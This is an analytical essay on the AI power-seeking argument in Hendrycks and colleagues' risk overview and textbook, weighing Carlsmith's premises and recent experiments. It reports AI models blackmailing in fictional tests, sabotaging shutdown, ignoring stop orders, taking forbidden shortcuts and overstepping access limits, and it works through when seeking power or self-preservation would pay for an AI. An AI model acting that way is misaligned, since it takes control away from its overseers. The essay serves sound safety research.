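# The Power-Seeking Argument in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

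## The two texts and the ideas they start from

The power-seeking argument describes one way people might lose control of artificial intelligence. Money, computing power, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. An AI system that pursues some goal competently may therefore try to secure them, and may end up competing with humans for them. If AI systems won that competition outright, humanity would lose control over its own future, an outcome called disempowerment. The argument does not require the systems to hate people or enjoy power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call it the Problem of Power-Seeking, one of the two influential arguments they examine. They say it holds only "under certain assumptions", and much of the dispute is about what those assumptions are.

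Two texts have brought the argument to readers outside the specialist literature. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside first posted "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (the Overview) in June 2023 and last revised it that October. Hendrycks returned to the subject as sole author of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which appeared on the preprint server arXiv in November 2024. CRC Press published it as a book dated 2025.

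### The Overview and its chapter on rogue AI

All three authors of the Overview worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The Center is best known for its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Overview came out a month later and reads like a long companion to it. It is aimed at policymakers and the general public more than at machine learning researchers, and it includes short fictional stories, sketches of how things could go well and lists of practical suggestions. An appendix answers common questions, such as why people could not just switch a dangerous system off.

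"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts the risks into four groups by their immediate cause. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, for instance by designing a pathogen. The AI race covers competition between companies or between states, which can push them to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to machines. Organizational risks are accidents caused by the combination of complex technology and careless institutions. The fourth group, which the paper calls rogue AI, covers systems that pursue goals against human interests, so the cause lies inside the system itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside regard this last group as unique to AI, since bad actors, races and accidents also occur with other dangerous technologies.

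Power-seeking is one of four mechanisms in the rogue-AI chapter. The other three are these:

- Proxy gaming: a system scores well on the measure its designers gave it while failing at what they wanted, like the boat-racing program that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016, which kept hitting the same three targets for points and never finished the race.
- Goal drift: a system's goals change after people have set them, for example because it keeps adapting to its surroundings or because competition favours systems with other goals.
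- Deception: a system misleads the people overseeing it, perhaps by behaving well until they stop watching or can no longer stop it.

Proxy gaming and goal drift are two ways an AI system could come to have the wrong goal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside point out that a wrong goal need not lead to disaster as long as people keep enough power to block whatever the system tries. People might lose that safeguard if the system seeks power, and they might fail to notice if it deceives them. The chapter also describes another route to disempowerment, in which people voluntarily hand over more and more control and discover years later that they cannot take it back.

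Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside hold these ideas less firmly than those in the rest of the paper. They introduce the chapter's contents as "more speculative technical mechanisms", in contrast to persistent threats such as malicious actors, and call the part on goal drift the most speculative of all. Readers could easily forget this caveat, because the chapter moves straight on to two real chatbots that embarrassed Microsoft. Tay was writing hateful tweets within a day of its release in 2016, and Bing threatened a philosophy professor in 2023. Both episodes are decent evidence that companies release systems they do not fully control, but they lend little support to the argument about power-seeking, because neither chatbot was trying to gain power.

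### Ends, means and instrumental convergence

The argument depends on an old distinction between ends and means. A terminal goal, which the Overview calls an "intrinsic goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone may want a painting because it is beautiful, and want money to buy paintings.

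Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different terminal goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, one person might want to open a bakery, another to sail to Iceland, and a third to put a daughter through medical school. Money, good health and staying alive for the next ten years would help all three. An observer who didn't know their terminal goals could still make a fair guess at some of their instrumental ones.

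The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in 2008, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis a few years later and brought it to a wide readership in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom paired it with a second thesis, that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Together the two are worrying because nobody can count on a very capable system having benign goals, and it may predictably seek to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goals are.

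The bakery example also separates three claims that discussions of AI often run together: that something would be useful, that seeking it would be sensible, and that an agent would in fact seek it. Money would be useful to the baker, but robbing a bank could still be a bad way to get it, since the baker might go to prison and could take out a loan instead. Even if robbery were the sensible plan, many bakers would never do it. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system even if seeking it were a bad bet, and a system might not seek power even where doing so would serve its goals. Instrumental convergence is most secure as a claim about usefulness, and it takes much more argument to support a forecast that AI systems will seek power over humans.

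### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to supply the rest, and the Overview relies on it. He wrote it as a long report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and made it public in April 2021. According to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude.

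Carlsmith confines the argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand, reasonably accurately, how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and the last column shows the running product.

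| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 14% |
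| 5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

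Premises 3 and 5 are the most doubtful. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected that making a system safe in every conceivable situation would be very difficult, but a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, with the abilities and oversight it actually has. He thought that training hard against any power-seeking people could observe might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems before release. The main opposing worry is that some systems would pass the tests by pretending, or that developers would deploy doubtful systems anyway because they were profitable or because a rival was about to deploy one.

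On premise 5, Carlsmith observed that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is terrible but far short of the end of human control. Disasters before that point would prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. An AI system that tried to take power would face humans with their own AI tools, and possibly other AI systems with different aims. He still put the chance that humans would fail to keep control at 40%, partly because the world's slow response to climate change made him think that clear warnings are sometimes not enough.

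The single figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. When Carlsmith multiplied low and high estimates for each premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also acknowledged a bias from discussing the subject mostly with people who were already worried about it. However, this kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is strictly a lower bound on its probability. The exercise is good at showing where people disagree, because someone who finds the whole argument far-fetched can say which of the six numbers they think is too high.

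Carlsmith condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite the essay under its main title and say their section "draws heavily" from it. They reduce the argument to three premises, which they call plausible but not certain, and don't attach a date or probability to any of them. This brevity is reasonable in a paper for a general audience, but someone who reads the argument only in the Overview will not learn that Carlsmith originally thought at least one of his premises was probably false.

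### From "it has been shown" to a textbook

Hendrycks and Mazeika had written about power-seeking in stronger terms a year earlier, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for machine learning researchers who wanted to think about existential risk ("x-risk"). It lists eight speculative hazards, the last of which is power-seeking. In the main text, they write mildly that power-seeking is a concern because power helps agents pursue their goals, and agents with many tasks therefore have an instrumental incentive to acquire it. The wording is stronger in the appendix, where they write that agents with more power are better able to accomplish their goals, and therefore "it has been shown that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power".

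The citation for "shown" is "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Its proofs concern optimal policies, which are perfect rules for choosing actions in a simplified mathematical world. They establish that in certain such worlds, keeping many options open is the best way to serve most of the goals one could write down. But a trained AI system is not an optimal policy, and its designers do not draw its goals at random from all the possible ones, so the theorems alone cannot establish what real systems have an incentive to do, let alone what they will do.

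Hendrycks and Mazeika knew that a model could have an incentive to gain power without acting on it, since elsewhere in the same paper they propose research on power aversion, which would include building models that dislike gaining power despite the instrumental incentive to do so. The Overview drops the claim that anyone had "shown" the incentive, along with the citation to Turner and colleagues. It relies on Carlsmith, an analogy with the behaviour of states and a few examples from AI research. The later wording describes the evidence more accurately.

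Hendrycks wrote the textbook for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, drawing on engineering, economics and international relations as well as machine learning. It contains the argument twice. The first chapter, "Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", is the 2023 paper with light edits. It omits the practical suggestions at the end of each part and makes some sentences more cautious. For example, the Overview says AI systems "could surpass" human intelligence relatively soon, while the textbook says it is "plausible that they could". The section on power-seeking was not softened in this way. It keeps the three premises word for word, along with the acknowledgement to Carlsmith and the same examples.

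Hendrycks describes that opening chapter as brief and informal, and promises more depth and rigour later. He returns to power in the third chapter, "Single-Agent Safety", where he gives it about ten pages, compared with two in the first. There he starts again from the question of what power is. In one heading he says only that seeking power "can be" instrumentally rational, and under it he gives reasons why an AI system might not seek power at all, before turning to the pressures that could push it to. He did not revise the three premises in light of that discussion, so the book contains both the confident short version of the argument and much of the material for questioning it.

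## How the Overview argues that AI systems might seek power

Section 5.3 of the Overview discusses how an AI agent with the wrong goal might become too powerful for people to stop. People decide how much power the agent starts with, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it might acquire more through legitimate means, deception or force. The next two pages explain why it might try.

### From fetching coffee to seeking power

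Control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal, and sometimes those surroundings are themselves a reason to seek power. Someone who wants only to stay alive, but who lives among possible attackers and can't count on anyone else to deter them, often has good reason to build up power as protection. Hendrycks and colleagues take this point from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who used it to explain why states that don't want conquest still compete for power. The argument depends on the environment being dangerous, which may not be true for an AI system that drafts emails for an accounting firm.

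Survival is useful too, even for trivial jobs. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone tells an AI agent to fetch coffee. The agent can't do this if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. But this agent only needs to survive until it delivers the coffee, and the obvious way to get that done is just to fetch it.

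A robot's reason to avoid being switched off can also disappear. For the coffee example, Hendrycks and colleagues cite "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others that mathematically models a robot whose owner may switch it off. In the model, a robot that is certain of its goal generally has an incentive to disable the switch. But if it is unsure what its owner wants, it can do better by leaving the switch alone, because the owner's decision to press it is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwelcome.

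Hendrycks and colleagues move from survival to power in a single sentence. They write that power and resources are also often useful, so "it is reasonable to think that more intelligent agents might develop them" as goals. In their view, people could therefore build a power-seeking AI without meaning to, and should expect this behaviour to emerge "sometimes" unless they deliberately push against it. "Sometimes" would be accurate even if only one system in ten thousand sought power. Developers also do push against such behaviour, so a forecast of what would happen if they didn't is a weak guide to how the systems they release will behave.

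The Overview's forecast depends on the kind of goal an agent has. An agent with a simple, easily achieved goal might gain little from more control over its surroundings. One with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek control, especially if people let it choose its own strategy and rarely check on it. People can therefore influence the danger, since they choose both the goal and the amount of supervision.

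A malicious person would want an AI agent to pursue ambitious goals without restrictions, and these conditions favour power-seeking. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has speculated that someone like Vladimir Putin might use AI this way. Companies with no bad intentions may still hand capable systems more and more tasks to get ahead of competitors or keep up with them.

Mistakes of this kind could be unusually hard to correct because an AI system with goals of its own might resist the attempt. Oil spills and nuclear contamination are difficult to clean up, but they offer no such resistance. People have learned to handle many hazards by trial and error, which works less well when the hazard adapts to each attempt.

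The last step is intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes an end in itself. People often want more money without having anything in mind to buy, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which receiving money activated the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes do. They suggest that something similar could happen in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards. If gaining power repeatedly went along with reward, the system might come to want power for its own sake. Even if its original goal were simple, such as fetching coffee, it would then have no reason to stop seeking power once it had achieved that goal. But they give no example of an AI system in which this has happened, so the step rests on an analogy with human brains.

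### Three premises and a cautious conclusion

The section ends with three premises, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "plausible but not certain":

1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and people may still find the imperfect ones attractive to deploy, partly because of competition.
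3. Some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

If all three are true, they conclude, power-seeking AIs "could lead to human disempowerment", which would be a catastrophe.

The first premise is easy to accept now that companies compete to sell AI agents. The second is also easy to accept, since perfect control of almost anything is harder than imperfect control, but it may be too weak. An imperfectly controlled agent might only make minor mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. Carlsmith's corresponding premise is stronger because it is specifically about unintended power-seeking.

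The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which has the least support and is worded more strongly than the discussion before it. A few paragraphs earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues write that some deployed agents "may seek power to achieve their goals". In the premise, "may" has become "will", and the agents now seek power "deliberately" and "over humans". Nothing between the two passages justifies the change. The argument about usefulness supports "may" quite well. To support "will", one would need to know what goals these agents have, whether the benefits of seeking power would outweigh the drawbacks for them, and whether their training has made them averse to it.

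The conclusion is weaker than the third premise, which makes it easier to support. "Some agents will seek power" does support "this could lead to disempowerment", just as "some bank employees will embezzle" supports "embezzlement could ruin a bank". But the premise doesn't establish how likely disempowerment is, since an agent might seek only a little power, or seek a lot and fail. Carlsmith covered these possibilities with separate premises about the scale of the damage and the permanent loss of human control. The Overview has no such premises and gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "could" means a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

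"Could" may be enough for their practical purpose, because they offer the premises only as reasons to pay attention to the risk. In the appendix, they suggest that a negligible existential risk would be something like 0.001% per century. By that standard, even the 1% at the bottom of Carlsmith's range would be far too high. Someone who accepts the standard can endorse the argument while thinking that AI systems will probably never take power.

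The Overview adds another caveat in its appendix, under the tenth frequently asked question, that AIs could pose a serious risk without a drive for power. It says people could cause a catastrophe by using AI maliciously or recklessly, and a system could do great harm through proxy gaming or goal drift. Competition is already pushing people to automate more and more, so humans might cede power that no AI system tried to take. Much of the Overview's case therefore doesn't depend on the power-seeking argument. And since people can cede power in this way, gradual automation is not evidence that AI systems seek it.

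An early version of the chapter gave more prominence to a sudden takeover, describing a "fast take-off" in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than humans and might then struggle with them for control. In the final version, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the term and wrote of a struggle with rogue AIs in the plural. They also replaced a brief list of ways an AI might gain power with a much longer one at the start of the chapter. They did not change the wording of the three premises. The revised chapter no longer depends on a contested forecast about the speed of AI progress, but the changes add no support for the claim that AI systems will seek power.

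### Hide-and-seek and the MACHIAVELLI games

The Overview contains two older pieces of experimental evidence that bear on the third premise. The first is a 2020 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing movable objects. The hiders earned rewards only for evading the seekers, and the seekers only for finding the hiders. During training, the hiders learned to build shelters out of the objects, although they earned no reward for building.

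This is good evidence that training can produce useful intermediate behaviour that nobody asked for. The Overview adds that using tools made the agents "more powerful", which is true in the limited sense that tools let them do more. The agents had no humans to gain power over, and the designers had set them against each other.

The second is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan, a colleague of Hendrycks and Mazeika, published with others in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based adventure games, with labels that let researchers count how often an agent seeks power, harms others or breaks ethical rules while pursuing a high score. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, and that they could steer agents towards less harmful play. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the benchmark for their claim that power-seeking will sometimes emerge by default.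 It is more relevant than hide-and-seek because it measures power-seeking directly. But people wrote these games as entertainment, and ruthless characters succeed in many good stories.

### Preferences about power

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". The 500 possible options included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

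They then fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If the formula predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the preferences are coherent. Coherence rose with capability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

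Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI, separating coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. They calculated how closely these scores correlated with each model's utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, and this didn't change with capability, measured by accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU. More capable models were strongly averse to coercive power, although a few still favoured it.

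If greater capability by itself made systems want power, both lines should have gone up, but one stayed flat and the other went down. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Overview, whose argument is about power as a means to other goals. A model could dislike a world in which AIs use force and still take a forbidden shortcut when it would help finish a job.

The result on corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes to one's values, looks more worrying. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and checked whether the model disliked the flip more when the original preference was stronger. This pattern was stronger in larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as lower corrigibility. They add that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. A model that strongly prefers saving a child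 to destroying a city will presumably dislike a future in which it prefers the reverse, and most people would be glad that it does. A low score may therefore reflect firm values, good or bad, rather than opposition to human correction.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) have since questioned how much these rankings mean. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they repeated the exercise with five models and 50 outcomes, but embedded the choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall order stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. They list self-preservation among the least stable subjects. Outcomes in which AIs gain computing power or internet access, the closest in their set to a measure of power, kept their order better than most. These results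 make the exact rankings doubtful but don't overturn the general finding about non-coercive power.

A more basic objection is that the preferences a model states on a questionnaire may not motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they had been capable of improving. None of the outcomes would have given an AI power, so the experiment did not test whether power would motivate a model.

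Some evidence also supports the original method. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and carry them out, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These preferences, such as avoiding tedious work, suggest that models have stable dispositions to choose some things over others, which falls short of a disposition to seek power.

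### Behaviour in tests and in the wild

Behavioural experiments bear more directly on the third premise, though the most alarming results come from the most contrived scenarios. Anthropic researchers found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in fictional scenarios. The company has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail tests. Other researchers reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks, but a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reviews such studies and notes that models may behave differently when they identify a scenario as a possible test, or may simply be following the role the story gives them.

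In *SysAdmin*, one of two 2026 studies that used more ordinary work, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar gave seven models a total of 2,800 routine jobs as administrators of an isolated computer system. They counted as power-seeking any attempt to acquire resources, avoid oversight or resist termination beyond what the job required. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs. The corrected rates ran from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. The Gemini figure probably overstates that model's power-seeking, because it tended to start later jobs in the queue before they were assigned, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power.

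The judge flagged power-seeking more often in longer jobs, in 8.7% of cases when jobs took 16 to 20 steps compared with 1.0% when they took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert with a valid code that told them to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. This resembles the resistance to correction that the Overview warns about, but the models said they refused because the message might be fake. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Ignoring a genuine order to stop is dangerous whatever the reason, though a model that suspects a forgery may still be trying to obey its real operators.

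The second study gives better evidence of why models misbehave. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits without approval. They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 trials. Models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The 5.1% is not purely a rate of rule-breaking, because 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

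Models took the shortcut more often when it was useful. When the official route was open, they took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 trials; when the researchers blocked that route, the number rose to 37. Among the versions that permitted the shortcut, models used it in 17 of 210 trials when it helped with the task and in only one when it didn't. Telling the model that the stakes were critical made no difference. The influence of usefulness is some of the best evidence for the instrumental part of the Overview's argument. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 trials to 4, which suggests that the tendency is fairly easy to weaken.

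Neither study found a model working towards control over people. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, and in most cases the model tried the official route first. But both studies used short tasks, while the Overview warns about systems pursuing ambitious goals with little supervision. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may have been too short for such behaviour to develop, and recommend tests lasting days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since, so the low rates in these tests may not apply to current systems.

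Real incidents have so far been closer to the budget shortcut than to an attempt to gain control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude overstepped restrictions on real websites, with an impact the company calls minimal. Some of this conduct might count as power-seeking under the broad definition in *SysAdmin*, which includes gaining access that a task doesn't require. But it doesn't amount to seeking power over humans, because getting past an obstacle on a website doesn't show that the model was trying to gain lasting influence over people or stop them from correcting it.

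## When the textbook says seeking power is rational

In the textbook's third chapter, Hendrycks first asks what it would mean for an AI system to have power, a question the Overview does not address. The answer affects the rest of the argument because some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful.

### Definitions of power

Hendrycks's broadest definition of power is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. He adds a list from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who sorted the ways people influence one another into force, reward, official position, group membership, expertise and information. An AI system could use several of these without using weapons. For example, a chatbot has some expert power as soon as its users trust it about medicine.

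He also offers a rough equation, Power = Resources × Intelligence. Resources include money, reputation, contracts and weapons, and intelligence means the ability to use them well. Because the two are multiplied, people could limit an AI system's power by capping either one. In practice the factors aren't independent, because a clever enough system might find ways to get resources that nobody gave it.

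The most precise definition is prospective power, which Hendrycks takes from the MACHIAVELLI paper. It measures how much influence an agent is likely to have, given how it actually behaves:

Power(π, s) = E[ Σ γᵗ |I(sₜ)| ], summing from t = 0 to t = n

Here s is the agent's current situation and π is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. I(sₜ) is its impact at step t, in whatever unit people care about, such as money or wellbeing. The discount factor γ makes later impact count for less. E is the average over all the ways events might unfold, weighted by likelihood.

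Suppose two agents have identical resources, and each can have an impact of 10 at each of three steps, with γ at 0.9 (these numbers are illustrative and not from the textbook). An agent that acted at every step would score 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If one agent acts with probability 0.9 at each step and the other with probability 0.1, their power is 0.9 × 27.1 = 24.39 and 0.1 × 27.1 = 2.71. The first agent has nine times as much power, although both could do exactly the same things.

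This makes prospective power an awkward measure of danger. A system with a 10% chance of using some terrible ability would get a low score, even though nobody would want to take that chance. The vertical bars in the formula also mean that helpful impact counts as much as harmful impact. If impact is measured in lives, a system that saves a thousand people has as much power as one that kills a thousand. This fits Hendrycks's remark that power is neither good nor bad on its own, but a developer who trained a system to have little prospective power would also be training it not to help.

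The textbook also lists behaviours that can count as power-seeking, including blackmail, copying oneself onto new computers, resisting monitoring and making people more dependent on AI. Blackmail is a clear case, but dependence is less clear, since people come to depend on a good navigation app without the app seeking anything.

### Useful to have, rational to seek

The most straightforward reason an AI system might seek power is that someone tells it to. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives the example of a person telling an AI to do "whatever it takes" to make as much money as possible. It is harder to say whether a system would seek power when nobody had asked it to.

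Hendrycks calls the usual argument, that power helps with almost any goal, "mostly tautological", because it is true by definition if power means the ability to achieve many goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs. Power of that kind is useful, but birthday candles are useful too if they cost nothing, and this doesn't show that superintelligent machines will seek either.

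The charge of tautology doesn't apply to every definition of power. An agent's prospective power, for example, could be useless to it. A clumsy robot that floods the kitchen greatly affects the household's wellbeing, but the flood doesn't help it make dinner.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves something slightly more substantial. He counts one situation as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does and more. An agent whose goals are drawn at random, and who chooses whatever best serves them on average, is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. It may also give something up or take a risk to get there. However, Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. An agent that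 is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from a few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to bring about the few outcomes it likes. We can't predict which of these kinds of power an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

Hendrycks thinks the more interesting question is whether power is rational to seek, which also depends on how hard it is to get. His best example is a driver who hates traffic. Becoming president would solve the problem, since the Secret Service closes roads for the motorcade, but avoiding rush hour is easier.

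### Reasons not to seek power

One drawback of seeking power is that it takes time. If someone sends a household robot to buy a carton of milk quickly, more money or political influence might help in principle, but acquiring them would take far longer than going to the shop. For the same reason, most people don't try to become billionaires, although a billion dollars would help with many of their goals. Gallow uses both examples to make the same point. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since he wrote an early draft of his paper during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and thanks Hendrycks for feedback, and the textbook recommends the paper as further reading.

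Seeking power can also provoke retaliation. Countries that threaten their neighbours often face sanctions, and a community of agents may band together against any member that grabs too much power. Hendrycks adds that power does not necessarily become easier to get as an AI system becomes more intelligent, because other AI systems will be improving too and could oppose it. This is reassuring only if the others notice in time and would rather stop the power-seeker than join it. The textbook itself lists secret coordination between AI systems as a power-seeking behaviour.

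An agent's values can also stop it from seeking power. An agent with ethical restrictions may refuse to take power by unacceptable means, and developers can train systems to reject actions that would give them too much. Hendrycks says this works only with "an imperfect level of reliability", and he concludes in the same chapter that nobody knows how to instil human values robustly in AI systems.

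Finally, power and self-preservation are means to a goal, and giving them up is sometimes the best way to achieve it. In one of Hendrycks's examples, an AI system protects a sensitive database on the same server it runs on. If it detects an intruder, shutting down the server may be the best defence, even though this also switches the system off. It would have more reason to do this if it trusted its human operators to understand what had happened and restart it.

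A calculation, again with made-up numbers, shows how such downsides can change the decision. Suppose a direct plan has a 95% chance of achieving a goal and downsides that reduce its value by 1, while a plan that starts by acquiring power has a 99% chance and downsides that reduce its value by 5. If achieving the goal is worth V, the direct plan is worth 0.95V − 1 on average and the power-seeking plan is worth 0.99V − 5. The power-seeking plan is better only if 0.04V is greater than 4, so V must be greater than 100, and a carton of milk is unlikely to be worth that much.

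If there is also a 10% chance that retaliation ruins the power-seeking plan, its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. This is below the direct plan's 0.95, and the power-seeking plan still uses more resources, so the direct plan is better however valuable the goal is. With these numbers, any risk of retaliation above about 4% would have the same effect.

But the result depends heavily on how likely the direct plan is to work. If it worked only 30% of the time, seeking power would be better for any goal worth more than about 7, even with the 10% risk of retaliation. Ambitious goals, such as ending a disease or winning a war, often have no direct plan that is likely to work. The models in the budget-shortcut experiments similarly took the forbidden route much more often once researchers had blocked the official one.

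In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith recommends this kind of comparison and admits that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He compares an agent's best way of going rogue with its best alternative. The choice depends on what the agent would gain from success, how it feels about what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to fail and how bad failure would be. Developers can therefore make power-seeking less attractive by improving the alternative or making failure more likely, even if they can't give the agent perfect values.

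Hendrycks ends his discussion of costs with a confusing summary. He says he has given some evidence that rational agency encourages agents to seek power "by default". Two sentences later, he says that AIs "may often not seek power". Both can be true if "by default" means only that an agent has some reason to seek power, which other reasons may outweigh. But then the first claim doesn't imply anything about how often AI systems will seek power. If "by default" means that they usually will, his own examples count against it. The second statement is the better summary.

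### Lessons from international relations

Hendrycks then asks whether an AI system's surroundings could push it to seek power anyway. The Overview had briefly compared AI systems with states, and he develops the comparison using structural realism, the theory in international relations that states seek power because no higher authority protects them. The textbook compares their position to dialing 911 and getting no answer. Structural realists, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, attribute power-seeking to this situation rather than to human nature, as older realists did. Their theory is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require AI systems to share human ambition.

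The textbook uses five conditions, the first two of which it treats as the main ones.

| Condition | For states | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| No protector | No world government will reliably defend them. | Some may operate where no authority would defend them. |
| Self-preservation | Survival comes before every other goal. | They might want to survive because survival helps with other goals, or because systems that preserve themselves become more common. |
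| Vulnerability | Other states can harm them. | Hackers, for example, could destroy them. |
| Rationality | They act rationally and care about the future. | Developers often design them to be rational and give them long-term goals. |
| Uncertainty | They can't be sure what other states intend. | They may not know what other agents intend, and may be unable to make credible promises of peace. |

Hendrycks says that AI systems would be in a similar position to power-seeking states when all five conditions hold, but that the conditions may not always hold. The argument needs uncertainty, which is easy to overlook in this list, because if every state wanted only to survive and they all knew this about one another, none would have much to fear.

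He describes four situations in which an AI system might have no protector:

- It operates outside the control of any company or government.
- It is involved in crime, so asking the authorities for help would put it at risk.
- The institutions around it collapse, for instance because a competitor destroys the company that runs it, or because of a world war or a lethal pandemic.
- It advises political leaders or helps to run a military.

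A system outside human control has already escaped, so that situation helps explain why a rogue AI would keep gathering power, but not why it would go rogue in the first place. The military example is weaker than it looks because the state lacks a protector, not the AI. An AI system that helps an army win wars is seeking power for its government, which may be very dangerous, but it needn't seek any for itself. Institutional collapse is more interesting because it could affect a system that people had controlled until then. But the collapse would give that system a reason to seek power only if it aimed to survive, or had a goal it had to survive to pursue.

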